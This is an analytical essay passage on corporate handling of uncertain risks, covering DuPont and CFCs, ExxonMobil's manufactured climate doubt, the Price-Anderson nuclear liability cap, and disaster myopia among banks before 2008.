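In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that CFCs escaping from spray cans and refrigerators destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions leave it unchanged. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and the hypothesis implied that most of the damage would come decades after the emissions.

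DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It told Congress in 1974, and newspaper readers in 1975, that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health by depleting the ozone layer. Kehoe had made much the same promise in 1925. But DuPont did not control the research into whether CFCs were harmful. NASA and other government agencies studied the stratosphere, and even the manufacturers' joint research fund went largely to university scientists who published their results.

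In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, and the government soon banned them in most spray cans. DuPont opposed further restrictions. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to limit total production, DuPont helped organise producers and users into a lobby called the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The proposal stalled under President Reagan, and DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes.

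The academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as chemists revised the reaction rates in their models. The company, which had asked everyone to wait for better data, could say that the wait had been worthwhile. Then in 1985 three British scientists reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40%, which no model had predicted.

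DuPont changed its position in two steps. In September 1986 it followed the Alliance in supporting an international limit on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve consumption by the end of the century. When three senators reminded DuPont's chairman of the company's promise, he replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence still did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had already declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

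### Why DuPont gave way

New evidence does not explain the first step well, because in September 1986 scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole, and DuPont still maintained that CFCs posed no imminent danger.

The prospect of regulation explains more. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency and obtained a timetable for a decision on CFCs. If the United States acted alone, as it had on spray cans, DuPont's European competitors could keep selling CFCs. An international limit would bind them too, so a company that expected some regulation had good reason to prefer a treaty.

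James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasise the profit that DuPont could make from regulation. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs remained legal and cheap. DuPont was well placed to develop them, and had said they could be ready in about five years if there was a market. A limit on production would also raise the price of the CFCs that producers could still sell. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to capture this windfall.

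The dates, however, do not fit the profit explanation well. DuPont's chairman resisted deeper cuts in early March 1988, which he would have had no reason to do if the company had been confident of making more money from substitutes. The substitutes still had to pass toxicity tests, and customers owned a huge stock of equipment designed for CFCs. The panel's report changed the evidence between 4 and 24 March, while the prospects for the substitutes stayed much the same, so the report best explains the timing of the second step.

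The panel's report made stricter regulation almost certain, so DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs does not show whether evidence alone can outweigh a firm's interest. DuPont's public promise may also have mattered, since the senators could quote it and the panel's findings seemed to meet its condition. European producers could read the same findings but took longer to accept a phase-out. Most plausibly, regulation and substitutes had made it affordable for DuPont to stop, and the evidence then determined when it did. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so it was giving up much less than an oil company would by leaving oil in the ground.

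DuPont took nearly fourteen years to keep its promise, a shorter delay than with leaded petrol. But some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, so by the time there was proof of harm, much of the later damage was already unavoidable. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

### ExxonMobil's research and its advertisements

Cigarette makers set the best-known precedent for manufacturing doubt. In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, their chief executives met in New York and agreed on a campaign of research and publicity that would keep open the question of whether smoking causes cancer. Critics accuse the oil industry of doing the same with global warming. The best-documented case is ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999.

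In 2015 journalists published internal Exxon documents about climate change from the late 1970s and 1980s. The company replied that the journalists had picked out a few statements, and it invited people to read all the documents. In response, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials" from the New York Times, which were advertisements in the style of opinion articles. Supran and Oreskes recorded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by humans.

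Some doubt was reasonable at the time. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first concluded that warming was real, and in 1995 it first concluded that humans were contributing. Supran and Oreskes therefore did not count doubts that warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts that humans were contributing in documents from 1995 or earlier.

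| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Expressed only unreasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | 5% or less |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

(The percentages are shares of the documents that took a position, and some documents did both.)

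The contrast is large, but the 80% figure for internal documents can mislead. Without the allowance for reasonable doubt, only 17% of them simply acknowledged human-caused warming, and 61% both acknowledged it and expressed doubt. A 1982 Exxon briefing is typical. It found "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but gave a best estimate of 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. Exxon's managers had received a serious forecast with its uncertainty honestly stated, but no proof.

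The advertisements came later, when there was less reason for doubt. Nine of those that expressed doubt appeared in 1997, when governments were about to negotiate emissions limits at Kyoto. One contained the claim that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play" in global warming. An advertisement in 2000 used reconstructed temperatures from the Sargasso Sea, and the scientist who produced the data called this "very misleading". Supran and Oreskes also found a 1988–89 Exxon plan to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

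Supran and Oreskes stress that this does not amount to concealing the research. Exxon's scientists published in journals and contributed to IPCC reports. But the median peer-reviewed paper in the sample had 21 citations, while the advertisements reached millions of readers and cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars. A company can therefore publish accurate research while its advertising spreads doubt to a much larger audience.

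### The dispute over method

Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020) reports that ExxonMobil objected to the study in a comment by its vice president for research, Vijay Swarup. He argued that the study used Mobil's advertisements to show that Exxon was inconsistent, although the two companies were separate until 1999. He also complained that the sample contained only a small fraction of Mobil's advertisements and came from a collection that Greenpeace had compiled, and he cited a critical review of the coding method.

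The first objection has some merit. Most of the internal documents came from Exxon, but most of the advertisements from before the merger came from Mobil, and Mobil's advertisements cannot contradict what only Exxon knew.

In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered with a 1983 Mobil report that described the possible warming, noted the scientific uncertainty, and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. A 1995 paper on climate science, which Mobil helped write for an industry coalition, is better evidence. It rejected contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. Mobil's 1997 advertisements can fairly be compared with this paper because the company and the period are the same.

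Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, checked the complaint about the sample by searching 1,448 advertisements. Most had nothing to do with climate. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 expressed only doubt, or 72%, compared with 81% in the original sample. From 1972 to 2009, the share was about half. The pattern held in the larger set, though the original sample had exaggerated it somewhat.

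Both sides had a stake in the result. ExxonMobil paid for the critical review, and according to Supran and Oreskes it did so to defend itself in lawsuits. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which supported campaigns against the company, helped to pay for the original study. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) points out that Oreskes had said in 2015 that "of course" Exxon had misled the public. She and Supran did the coding themselves. They agreed on 93% of the codings about human-caused warming when they checked a sample independently, but two people with similar views can share a bias. They published the quotations behind their judgements, which is the best protection against this. ExxonMobil had earlier replied to the study with sentences from two advertisements, and *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Oreskes and Supran, 2017) answered that the study had already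 included both.

A finding that ExxonMobil misled the public does not establish that it broke the law. In 2019 a New York judge rejected the state's claim that the company had deceived investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. The case did not settle whether the advertisements were honest.

### Scoring the company's forecasts

For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every known forecast of rising temperatures that Exxon or ExxonMobil scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16 forecasts in seven internal memos and five published papers. The company's scientists had modelled 12 of the forecasts themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from elsewhere.

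The researchers compared the predicted warming per decade with the warming that followed. Ten of the 16 forecasts matched within the margin of error. A good climate model can still give a wrong forecast if the future emissions entered into it are wrong. When a second test corrected for this, 12 of the 16 passed. On average the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent forecasts.

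They also gave each forecast a "skill score", where 100% means perfect agreement with observations and zero means no better than assuming no change. The company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the scenario.

In 1999, ExxonMobil's chief executive said that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation", as Fortune (2023) recounts. That is hard to reconcile with the forecasts in the company's files. But a forecast can turn out to be right even if its author was unsure of it, and a score calculated in 2023 benefits from hindsight. In 1999 there were only about two decades of warming to check the early forecasts against. The company's scientists had forecast about as much warming as other scientists had, which is more telling because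 the company could have known it at the time.

ExxonMobil practically conceded this point in its reply. Its spokesman said that the company's understanding of the climate had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community", according to Scientific American. He meant that the company had no secret knowledge, which seems correct. But if it knew what other scientists knew, it was using its advertisements to dispute a conclusion that its own researchers shared. This is the strongest kind of evidence for manufactured doubt, although it doesn't show what the executives who approved the advertisements believed. They could have trusted the doubters over their own staff because they preferred what the doubters said.

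### When doubt is worth buying

Yann Bramoullé and Caroline Orset built an economic model of this behaviour in *Manufacturing Doubt* (2018). In the model, scientists assign some probability to an industry's product being harmful. The industry can pay to produce reassuring evidence, which citizens give the same weight as independent science. The government is well-meaning but populist, so it chooses the policy that would be best if the citizens' beliefs were true. The industry can therefore influence policy just by persuading the public, without convincing scientists or bribing officials.

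In the model, a firm spends more on creating doubt as the scientific case against it grows, up to a point, and then suddenly stops.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose regulation would cost a firm $100 million if the public were certain of harm, and proportionally less if it were less sure. The public starts with the scientists' probability. Each reassuring study costs $10 million and halves the public's odds of harm. If scientists put the probability at 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. One study reduces them to 2 to 1, or 67%, and four studies reduce them to 1 to 4, or 20%.

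| Scientists' probability of harm | Studies the firm buys | Public's probability afterwards | Firm's total cost | Cost without any studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 50% | 2 | 20% | $40 million | $50 million |
| 80% | 4 | 20% | $60 million | $80 million |
| 95% | 6 | 23% | $83 million | $95 million |
| 99% | 0 | 99% | $99 million | $99 million |

When the public is 99% certain of the harm, a firm would need about nine studies to reassure them. Including the cost of the remaining regulation, this would come to $106 million, more than giving in would cost. A smaller campaign would be even worse value, because one or two studies would make almost no difference to what people believe. The firm therefore spends the most shortly before it gives up.

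DuPont's sudden reversal in March 1988 and the burst of oil advertisements in 1997, after the IPCC had reached its conclusion, both seem to fit this pattern. Neither is a proper test of the model, because it was designed with such industries in mind. The model also leaves out the substitutes that made giving up easier for DuPont. But it suggests why an oil company might hold out longer. If $1 billion were at stake and studies cost the same as before, the firm in the example would still pay for them to create doubt when scientists were 99.99% sure.

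The result assumes that citizens can't tell, or don't care, who paid for a study. If they discounted the firm's studies so that each one reduced the odds by only a sixth, no study would save the firm more than about $4.6 million, and at $10 million each it would never buy any. Disclosing who paid could therefore help a great deal, if people understood what the disclosure meant and discounted the study enough.

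In all these cases, the scientists' probability rises because evidence accumulates. Blood tests and satellites can measure a harm that builds up gradually, but not a disaster that causes no damage until it happens. Scientists may therefore put the probability of such a disaster at 50% for decades, and in the example a firm can keep the public's estimate at 20% for $20 million. If the scientists themselves say 20%, the firm doesn't need to spend anything on creating doubt, even though a 20% chance of a catastrophe would be an enormous risk.

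## Nuclear power and the liability cap of 1957

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, no American company had ever run a nuclear power station, so the companies had no safety record to cite. They told Congress that a catastrophic reactor accident was extremely unlikely, but also that they could not go ahead unless someone else agreed to pay for the damage if one happened.

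### "Remote" risks that nobody would carry

Willis Gale, chairman of Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, thought the hazard extremely remote. But he told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which controlled nuclear legislation, that utilities needed cover against a catastrophe if they were to build reactors. Since everyone would benefit from atomic power, he asked, "why not have the risk shared by all the people"? Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison spoke of the "absolute necessity" of insurance. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) quotes many such statements from the hearings.

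Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison of New York, at first said the company was large enough to start building its reactor without insurance, because he expected insurers to solve the problem before the reactor was ready to run. At a closed seminar in March 1956, he said the company would build the reactor but not load the fuel until someone had solved the problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction.

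None of these men claimed that an accident was impossible. One industry witness called it "extremely improbable but not entirely negligible", and others also admitted in public that one could happen. They assured people that an accident was unlikely, but nobody could measure the probability.

Insurers could examine the danger more closely than most outsiders because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, let ten insurance executives study its records and visit its plants. In June 1955 they reported that the potential catastrophe, "although remote", was more serious than anything known in industry. In October they thought they could write about $25 million of liability cover for each plant. By May 1956 the insurance companies had organised three syndicates, which together could offer $60 million to $65 million. No other American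 industry had ever obtained more than $15 million.

### The worst case and the Price-Anderson Act

The Joint Committee asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The AEC passed the question to scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory and published their answer in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. It dealt with a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts, enough to generate 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. The scientists estimated that in the worst case an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

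The AEC called the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident "exceedingly low" but had too little experience to calculate it. Its educated guess, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, spanned a 10,000-fold range. The guess came from a poll of experts, according to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), and the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. The public remembered the estimated deaths better than the odds, and Time later judged that this one accident example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument.

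The study had little effect on Congress, which passed the Price-Anderson Act that year with little debate. For each plant, private insurers would provide the first $60 million of compensation and the government up to $500 million more. The Act capped liability at $560 million, and victims with further losses would have to appeal to Congress. The cap was 8% of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. The Act covered plants that the AEC licensed in the next ten years, and their owners paid an annual fee.

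The $500 million cap was an arbitrary figure that James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, accepted it because he doubted that Congress would sign a "blank check". The AEC had asked for unlimited government cover, arguing that any particular ceiling had "no sound basis" and might leave victims without full compensation. The utilities also wanted complete cover. The industry got the indemnity it had asked for, but legislators worried about the budget limited the amount.

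### The update of 1964–65

In 1964 Chet Holifield, a member of the Joint Committee, asked the AEC almost in passing to update WASH-740 before requesting an extension of the Act. Some AEC officials expected the results to be less alarming, because engineers had learned a great deal about reactors since 1957. But reactors had also grown larger, so they contained more radioactive material.

The Brookhaven scientists now considered a plant with an electric output of 1,000 megawatts. They assumed that the core melted, the safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment, the shell meant to keep radioactivity in. Such an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. One estimate was 45,000 deaths, 13 times the 1957 figure, and the projected damage was $17 billion. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also gives a figure of 100,000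 injuries. The scientists soon decided to leave casualties out of the report because the numbers were very uncertain and they expected an emotional reaction.

The AEC's officials hoped that a low probability would make these consequences less frightening, but Brookhaven declined to estimate one. The AEC therefore hired the Planning Research Corporation, which looked at about 1,500 reactor-years of American operation. The firm was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor per year, and it believed the true figure was lower. The one-in-500 limit is what the rule of three gives for 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe (3 divided by 1,500), so the firm had learned little beyond the fact that none had happened yet. A second method, which relied partly on expert judgement, gave odds so small that on its most pessimistic assumption a reactor running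 since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

The officials now faced a dilemma, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the successor to the AEC's safety work, describes in its history of the period. If the study assumed the safety systems worked, hardly any radioactivity would escape, and it would be hard to explain why the industry needed Price-Anderson. If the study assumed they failed, opponents of nuclear power would quote the results. The opponents included the coal industry, which was already asking why taxpayers should insure plants that their owners called safe.

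In January 1965 Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge, showed the drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association. The committee wanted a few bland sentences in place of the study. Its chairman, Harold Vann, asked what purpose a report would serve if its assumptions "depart so far from reality". This was a reasonable objection to publishing a worst case without a probability, and Beck had drafted a discussion of probability to go with the study. The AEC also withheld that discussion, which included the one-in-500 figure and a warning that cracks and corrosion in several plants could have led to serious accidents.

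On 18 June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter instead. He wrote that major accidents were "still more remote" than in 1957 but that the damage could be "substantially more", and that both points strengthened the case for extending Price-Anderson. Reporters at the trade journal *Nucleonics* had found out about the study, but Ramey, by now an AEC commissioner, telephoned the editors and persuaded them not to print anything about it.

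Seaborg's letter contained no obvious falsehood, and Holifield had approved a draft, but the AEC concealed figures that bore directly on the danger. Congress learned enough to see why companies wanted cover, while the public could not compare the danger with the cap. By early 1971 the AEC had also refused requests from anti-nuclear campaigners and Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, though it promised Gravel an entirely new study.

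### The judgment-proof problem

A firm can take too much risk with other people's safety even if it knows exactly how great the danger is and admits it. Steven Shavell (1986) explained why with a simple model in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, using an electricity company's decision whether to build a nuclear plant as one example.

Suppose an accident would do harm *h*, and a firm that spends *x* a year on precautions faces a yearly accident probability *p*(*x*). Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, is smallest. But a firm with assets *y* can't pay more than *y*, so if *y* is less than *h*, it minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead.

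Suppose a firm owns $100 million and an accident would do $1 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $3 million a year would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $10 million | $1 million |
| Expected yearly loss with it | $2 million | $0.2 million |
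| Yearly saving from the precaution | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $3 million | $3 million |

The precaution would bring society a net gain of $5 million a year, but the firm would lose $2.2 million, so the firm declines to take it. The firm would need more than $375 million in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

This assumes that the firm is liable for any accident it causes. Shavell shows that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Taking the precaution would then remove the firm's whole expected loss, so a firm with assets of $300 million would take it, though one with $100 million still would not.

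The same gap affects whether the firm builds the plant. Even with the precaution, the plant costs society $5 million a year: $3 million for the precaution and $2 million in expected harm. If the plant earned $4 million a year before these costs, nobody should build it. But the firm expects to lose only $1 million a year from accidents, so it builds the plant and leaves out the precaution. Shavell calls this excessive engagement in risky activities.

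Shavell also finds that such firms have little reason to buy insurance. If the firm did not take the precaution, a fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million a year. Nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the firm would otherwise leave to its victims. In his model, even a firm that dislikes risk buys no cover if its assets are low enough.

The liability cap also gives the firm less reason to find out the true risk. If that risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the public's expected loss would rise by $10 million but the firm's by only $1 million. A study that could reveal the higher risk is therefore worth much less to the firm than to the public.

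### When compulsory insurance helps

If the law makes the firm buy full cover, the result depends on whether the insurer can check that the firm has taken the precaution. If it can, it will charge $10 million without the precaution and $2 million with it. The firm then saves $8 million in premiums by spending $3 million on the precaution, as society would want. If the plant isn't worth its risks, the premium will also deter the firm from building it.

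But insurers cannot easily check some precautions. Shavell's example is how well a utility trains its reactor operators. Suppose better training costs $0.5 million a year and cuts the accident probability by the same 0.8 percentage points. An uninsured firm with $100 million in assets would pay for the training, because it would reduce the firm's expected loss by $0.8 million. A fully insured firm would not, because its premium would stay the same and the insurer would pay for an accident, so compulsory insurance would make the plant more dangerous in this case.

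Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares this with a rule that lets only firms with enough assets take part. When insurers can't see how careful a firm is, the asset rule may work better, because the firm keeps its own money at risk. But it shuts out some poorer firms whose activity would be worth more than the harm it is likely to cause. In his model, requiring a firm to own the full $1 billion would therefore be too strict.

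Direct safety regulation can force a firm to take a precaution regardless of the firm's assets, provided the regulator knows which precautions matter. But it doesn't make the firm pay for the risk that remains, so the firm may still build too much.

### The defence of the cap, and its price

These results help explain why Price-Anderson was more than a favour to the industry. Without it, a utility with $100 million of its own and the full $60 million of private cover could have paid victims at most $160 million. Unlimited liability, which Japan later imposed on its nuclear operators, would not have raised that amount. The Act guaranteed up to $560 million. A preliminary report for the Atomic Industrial Forum in 1956 had helped make compensating the public as important in the debate as protecting the companies.

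The government's $500 million did nothing to encourage care, because the annual fee didn't depend on how well a firm ran its plant. Encouraging care was left mainly to the AEC's licensing system. The insurance executives had said in 1955 that it was "absolutely necessary" to keep a committee of safety experts and strict standards as a condition of any licence.

Licensing did sometimes stop a plant. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build a reactor at Bodega Head, close to the San Andreas fault in northern California. Government geologists thought an earthquake could move the ground there by up to three feet. The company designed a reactor to sit on a bed of special sand, and the AEC's independent advisers approved it. In October 1964 the regulatory staff refused to rely on "unverified engineering principles", and the company withdrew after spending $4 million and digging a hole 73 feet deep.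 Still, the AEC was also supposed to promote nuclear power, and critics had reason to say that it leaned towards granting permits.

Officials disagreed about whether the indemnity was a subsidy. The AEC's staff first proposed charging each plant $100 a year for paperwork, since they could not calculate a proper premium. The Bureau of the Budget replied that the protection had a monetary value, so anyone who received it free was getting a subsidy. The coal industry, which competed with nuclear power, made the same argument.

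The size of the subsidy depends almost entirely on the probability of an accident. The calculation below assumes that the only possible accident is the $7 billion worst case estimated in 1957.

| Yearly chance per reactor | Expected cost of the government's layer | Expected losses above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (lowest guess, 1957) | $0.50 | $6 |
| 1 in 100,000 (highest guess, 1957) | $5,000 | $64,000 |
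| 1 in 500 (upper limit, 1965) | $1 million | $13 million |

At the top of the table, the subsidy is negligible. At the bottom, it is about $14 million per reactor per year if it includes all the harm that the companies did not have to pay for. But most of that harm would have gone unpaid even without the Act, and a utility with $100 million would itself have expected to lose only about $0.2 million a year at those odds. A critic who counts the victims' losses and a defender who counts the firm's savings can therefore reach very different figures from the same probability.

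Congress has renewed the Act several times, most recently in 2024, when it extended it to 2065. A 1975 amendment required reactor owners to insure one another. After a serious accident at any plant, each owner must contribute up to a fixed amount, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. These contributions have replaced the government's layer of coverage for commercial power reactors, and together with private insurance they come to roughly $16 billion. Adjusted for the roughly tenfold rise in prices since 1965, that is about a tenth of the damage in the unpublished worst case.

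### Does wanting cover betray disbelief?

The companies could have believed their own reassurance and still refused to stake their business on it. Suppose a utility sincerely put the chance of a $7 billion accident at one in 100,000 a year. The expected damage would be only $70,000 a year, but a single accident would bankrupt the whole company, coal plants included. Its directors could reasonably refuse that gamble, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Insurers would not sell utilities enough cover at any price.

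The managers may also have needed protection from liability to satisfy investors. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, observes that investors shy away from unlimited liability for risks they only partly understand. Even a manager who was sure his reactor was safe would have had to raise money from investors who had doubts.

The companies also had a reason to exaggerate their reluctance while Congress was deciding whether to help. Searing threatened to leave his reactor without fuel. Doing so would have been expensive, and therefore evidence of real doubt, but Congress acted before he had to carry out the threat. Accepting the indemnity afterwards is even weaker evidence of doubt, because a company with complete confidence in its reactors would also take nearly free protection.

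To make such choices more informative, Simkovic proposes that the government charge firms of similar size the same price for limited liability and see which ones buy it. Firms that privately thought their work dangerous would be more likely to buy the protection, and regulators could look more closely at industries where many did. Differences in wealth and dislike of risk would still make the results harder to interpret.

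John Palfrey, an AEC commissioner, made a better argument from the same facts in March 1965. He was not hostile to the indemnity and had helped direct the Forum's 1956 report on it. The AEC was then considering reactors in cities, and he told his colleagues that its position amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies to assume. This criticism holds even if the companies were sincere. If they could reasonably refuse a tiny chance of losing everything they owned, people living near a reactor, whom nobody had asked, could feel the same way about their lives and homes.

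A company's wish for insurance is harder to reconcile with more extreme claims of safety. At the end of the 1960s, experts were arguing about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when it was needed. According to Wellock, General Electric put the odds of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. This did not contradict the company's earlier request for cover, because the estimate applied to only one kind of accident. If a company believed the same about every kind, even very cautious directors would have no use for insurance. But other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability of a shutdown failure between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Estimates as small as General Electric's usually assume that backup parts fail independently, but a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

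## Banks before the crisis of 2008

Unlike the nuclear companies, which asked for protection before they took the risk, the banks at the centre of the 2008 crisis kept much of their risk on their own books, and several failed. Their records and their employees' private finances are therefore a good test of whether people who profit from a risk knowingly hide it or stop seeing it.

Before the crisis, banks practised securitisation: they bought home loans, pooled thousands of them and sold investors claims on the repayments. These claims looked safe as long as house prices rose, because a borrower who couldn't pay could sell the house or take out a new loan. Average prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns had to sell itself to a rival. In September another investment bank, Lehman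 Brothers, went bankrupt, and the US government rescued AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed many mortgage securities.

In August 2007, when house prices were already falling, Joseph Cassano of AIG told investors that it was hard "to even see a scenario within any kind of realm of reason" in which AIG would lose a dollar on its guarantees (quoted in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014). By early 2009 AIG had lost more than $60 billion on such contracts. The remark alone does not show whether Cassano believed it.

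### Disaster myopia

One theory of how bankers could sincerely miss such a danger comes from an earlier crisis. In the 1970s large American banks lent heavily to developing countries, and in August 1982 some of the biggest borrowers began to have trouble paying. At the end of that year, nine leading banks' loans to Brazil averaged nearly half their capital, and their loans to Mexico almost as much. Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, explained this lending with two mental shortcuts.

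People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. By the 1970s, four decades had passed since the last wave of countries defaulting, and most bankers who remembered it had retired. Managers also can't study every conceivable disaster, so they have a threshold of concern, a probability below which they treat a risk as zero. The same kind of threshold keeps people from insuring against unlikely losses. As a quiet period lengthens, the perceived probability of a shock falls below the threshold. Meanwhile the bank lends more and keeps less capital in reserve, so a shock would do more damage.

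If the true chance of a shock is 2% a year, the chance of going 25 years without one is about 60% (0.98^25). A banker who ignores the danger throughout a 25-year career will therefore probably never be proved wrong.

It is reasonable to lower an estimate of risk after a quiet period, but not by much. For example, an analyst might start out thinking that the yearly chance of a shock is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%, for an average of 1.1%. After 25 years without a shock, she should lower this average only to about 0.9%. Guttentag and Herring note that a careful statistician's estimate would also approach zero over a very long interval, but bankers' estimates do so much sooner.

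Better information could correct the error, but the conditions that produce the error also discourage managers from seeking that information. Banks routinely lent to countries without adequate figures on what those countries already owed. Loan officers' pay depended on current revenue, and by the time a shock came they might be working for another bank. Banks also hoped that governments would rescue them. A rescue was more likely if many banks were in trouble together, so it was safer to make the same loans as everyone else. Banks also believed they could get their money back in time because they lent for short periods. One well-informed bank can do that, but a country can't repay all its lenders at once.

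In *Why banks failed the stress test* (2009), Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, describes a meeting between British officials and a group of bankers a few years before the crisis. The officials asked about the banks' stress tests, which calculate what a bank would lose in a bad scenario, and learned that the scenarios were very mild. The other bankers stared at their shoes when one explained that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. If such a shock came, he said, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to save the bank.

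This is a single anecdote, and Haldane told it after the crash, when his own institution also had to explain its conduct. But first-hand accounts of information avoidance are rare. The banker could evidently imagine a severe shock but saw no reason to calculate its effects.

Banks could make other errors without any such calculation of self-interest. They based their risk models on data from roughly 1998 to 2007, when the economy was unusually calm. Over the long run, British economic growth had varied about four times as much as it did in that decade. Haldane calculates that a seller of insurance against British shares falling by half would have charged only about a tenth of the proper premium if it had relied on data from the calm decade. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said that his bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily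 losses followed a bell curve, even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations would occur about once in the age of the universe, so the sensible conclusion was that the model was wrong.

Haldane thinks the authorities were just as prone to underestimating the risk. The stress tests they required also relied too heavily on the calm years, although regulators earned no bonuses from the boom. So a financial stake can't fully explain the mistake, though regulators may have picked up some of their confidence from the banks.

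### Can anyone prove it?

Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove disaster myopia, even after a shock. To show that a bank underestimated a risk, one must know how large the risk was, and a single crash is compatible with a yearly probability of 2% or of 0.02%, so a bank that understood the odds perfectly could still have been unlucky. They compare themselves to doctors who recognised a disease by its symptoms before anyone knew its cause. A telling symptom is that a bank has no figures on how much it would lose in a shock.

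This is a serious weakness in the hypothesis, but some evidence still supports it. Guttentag and Herring had warned in May 1980 that the chance of a shock in international lending seemed to be rising, so they were not relying entirely on hindsight. An economist also estimated the perceived risk of default from the interest rates that banks charged, and found that it fell between 1976 and 1980 for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, while these countries' finances were, if anything, becoming more fragile.

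Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, tried to test the disaster myopia hypothesis with data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They measured risk-taking by dividing a bank's liquid assets by its long-term liabilities, a ratio meant to capture how much the bank depends on short-term borrowing. Risk-taking in one year strongly predicted risk-taking in the next, with a coefficient of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Risk-taking was higher when economies were growing, and it rose in the years before 2007 and then fell. They conclude that banks suffered from disaster myopia.

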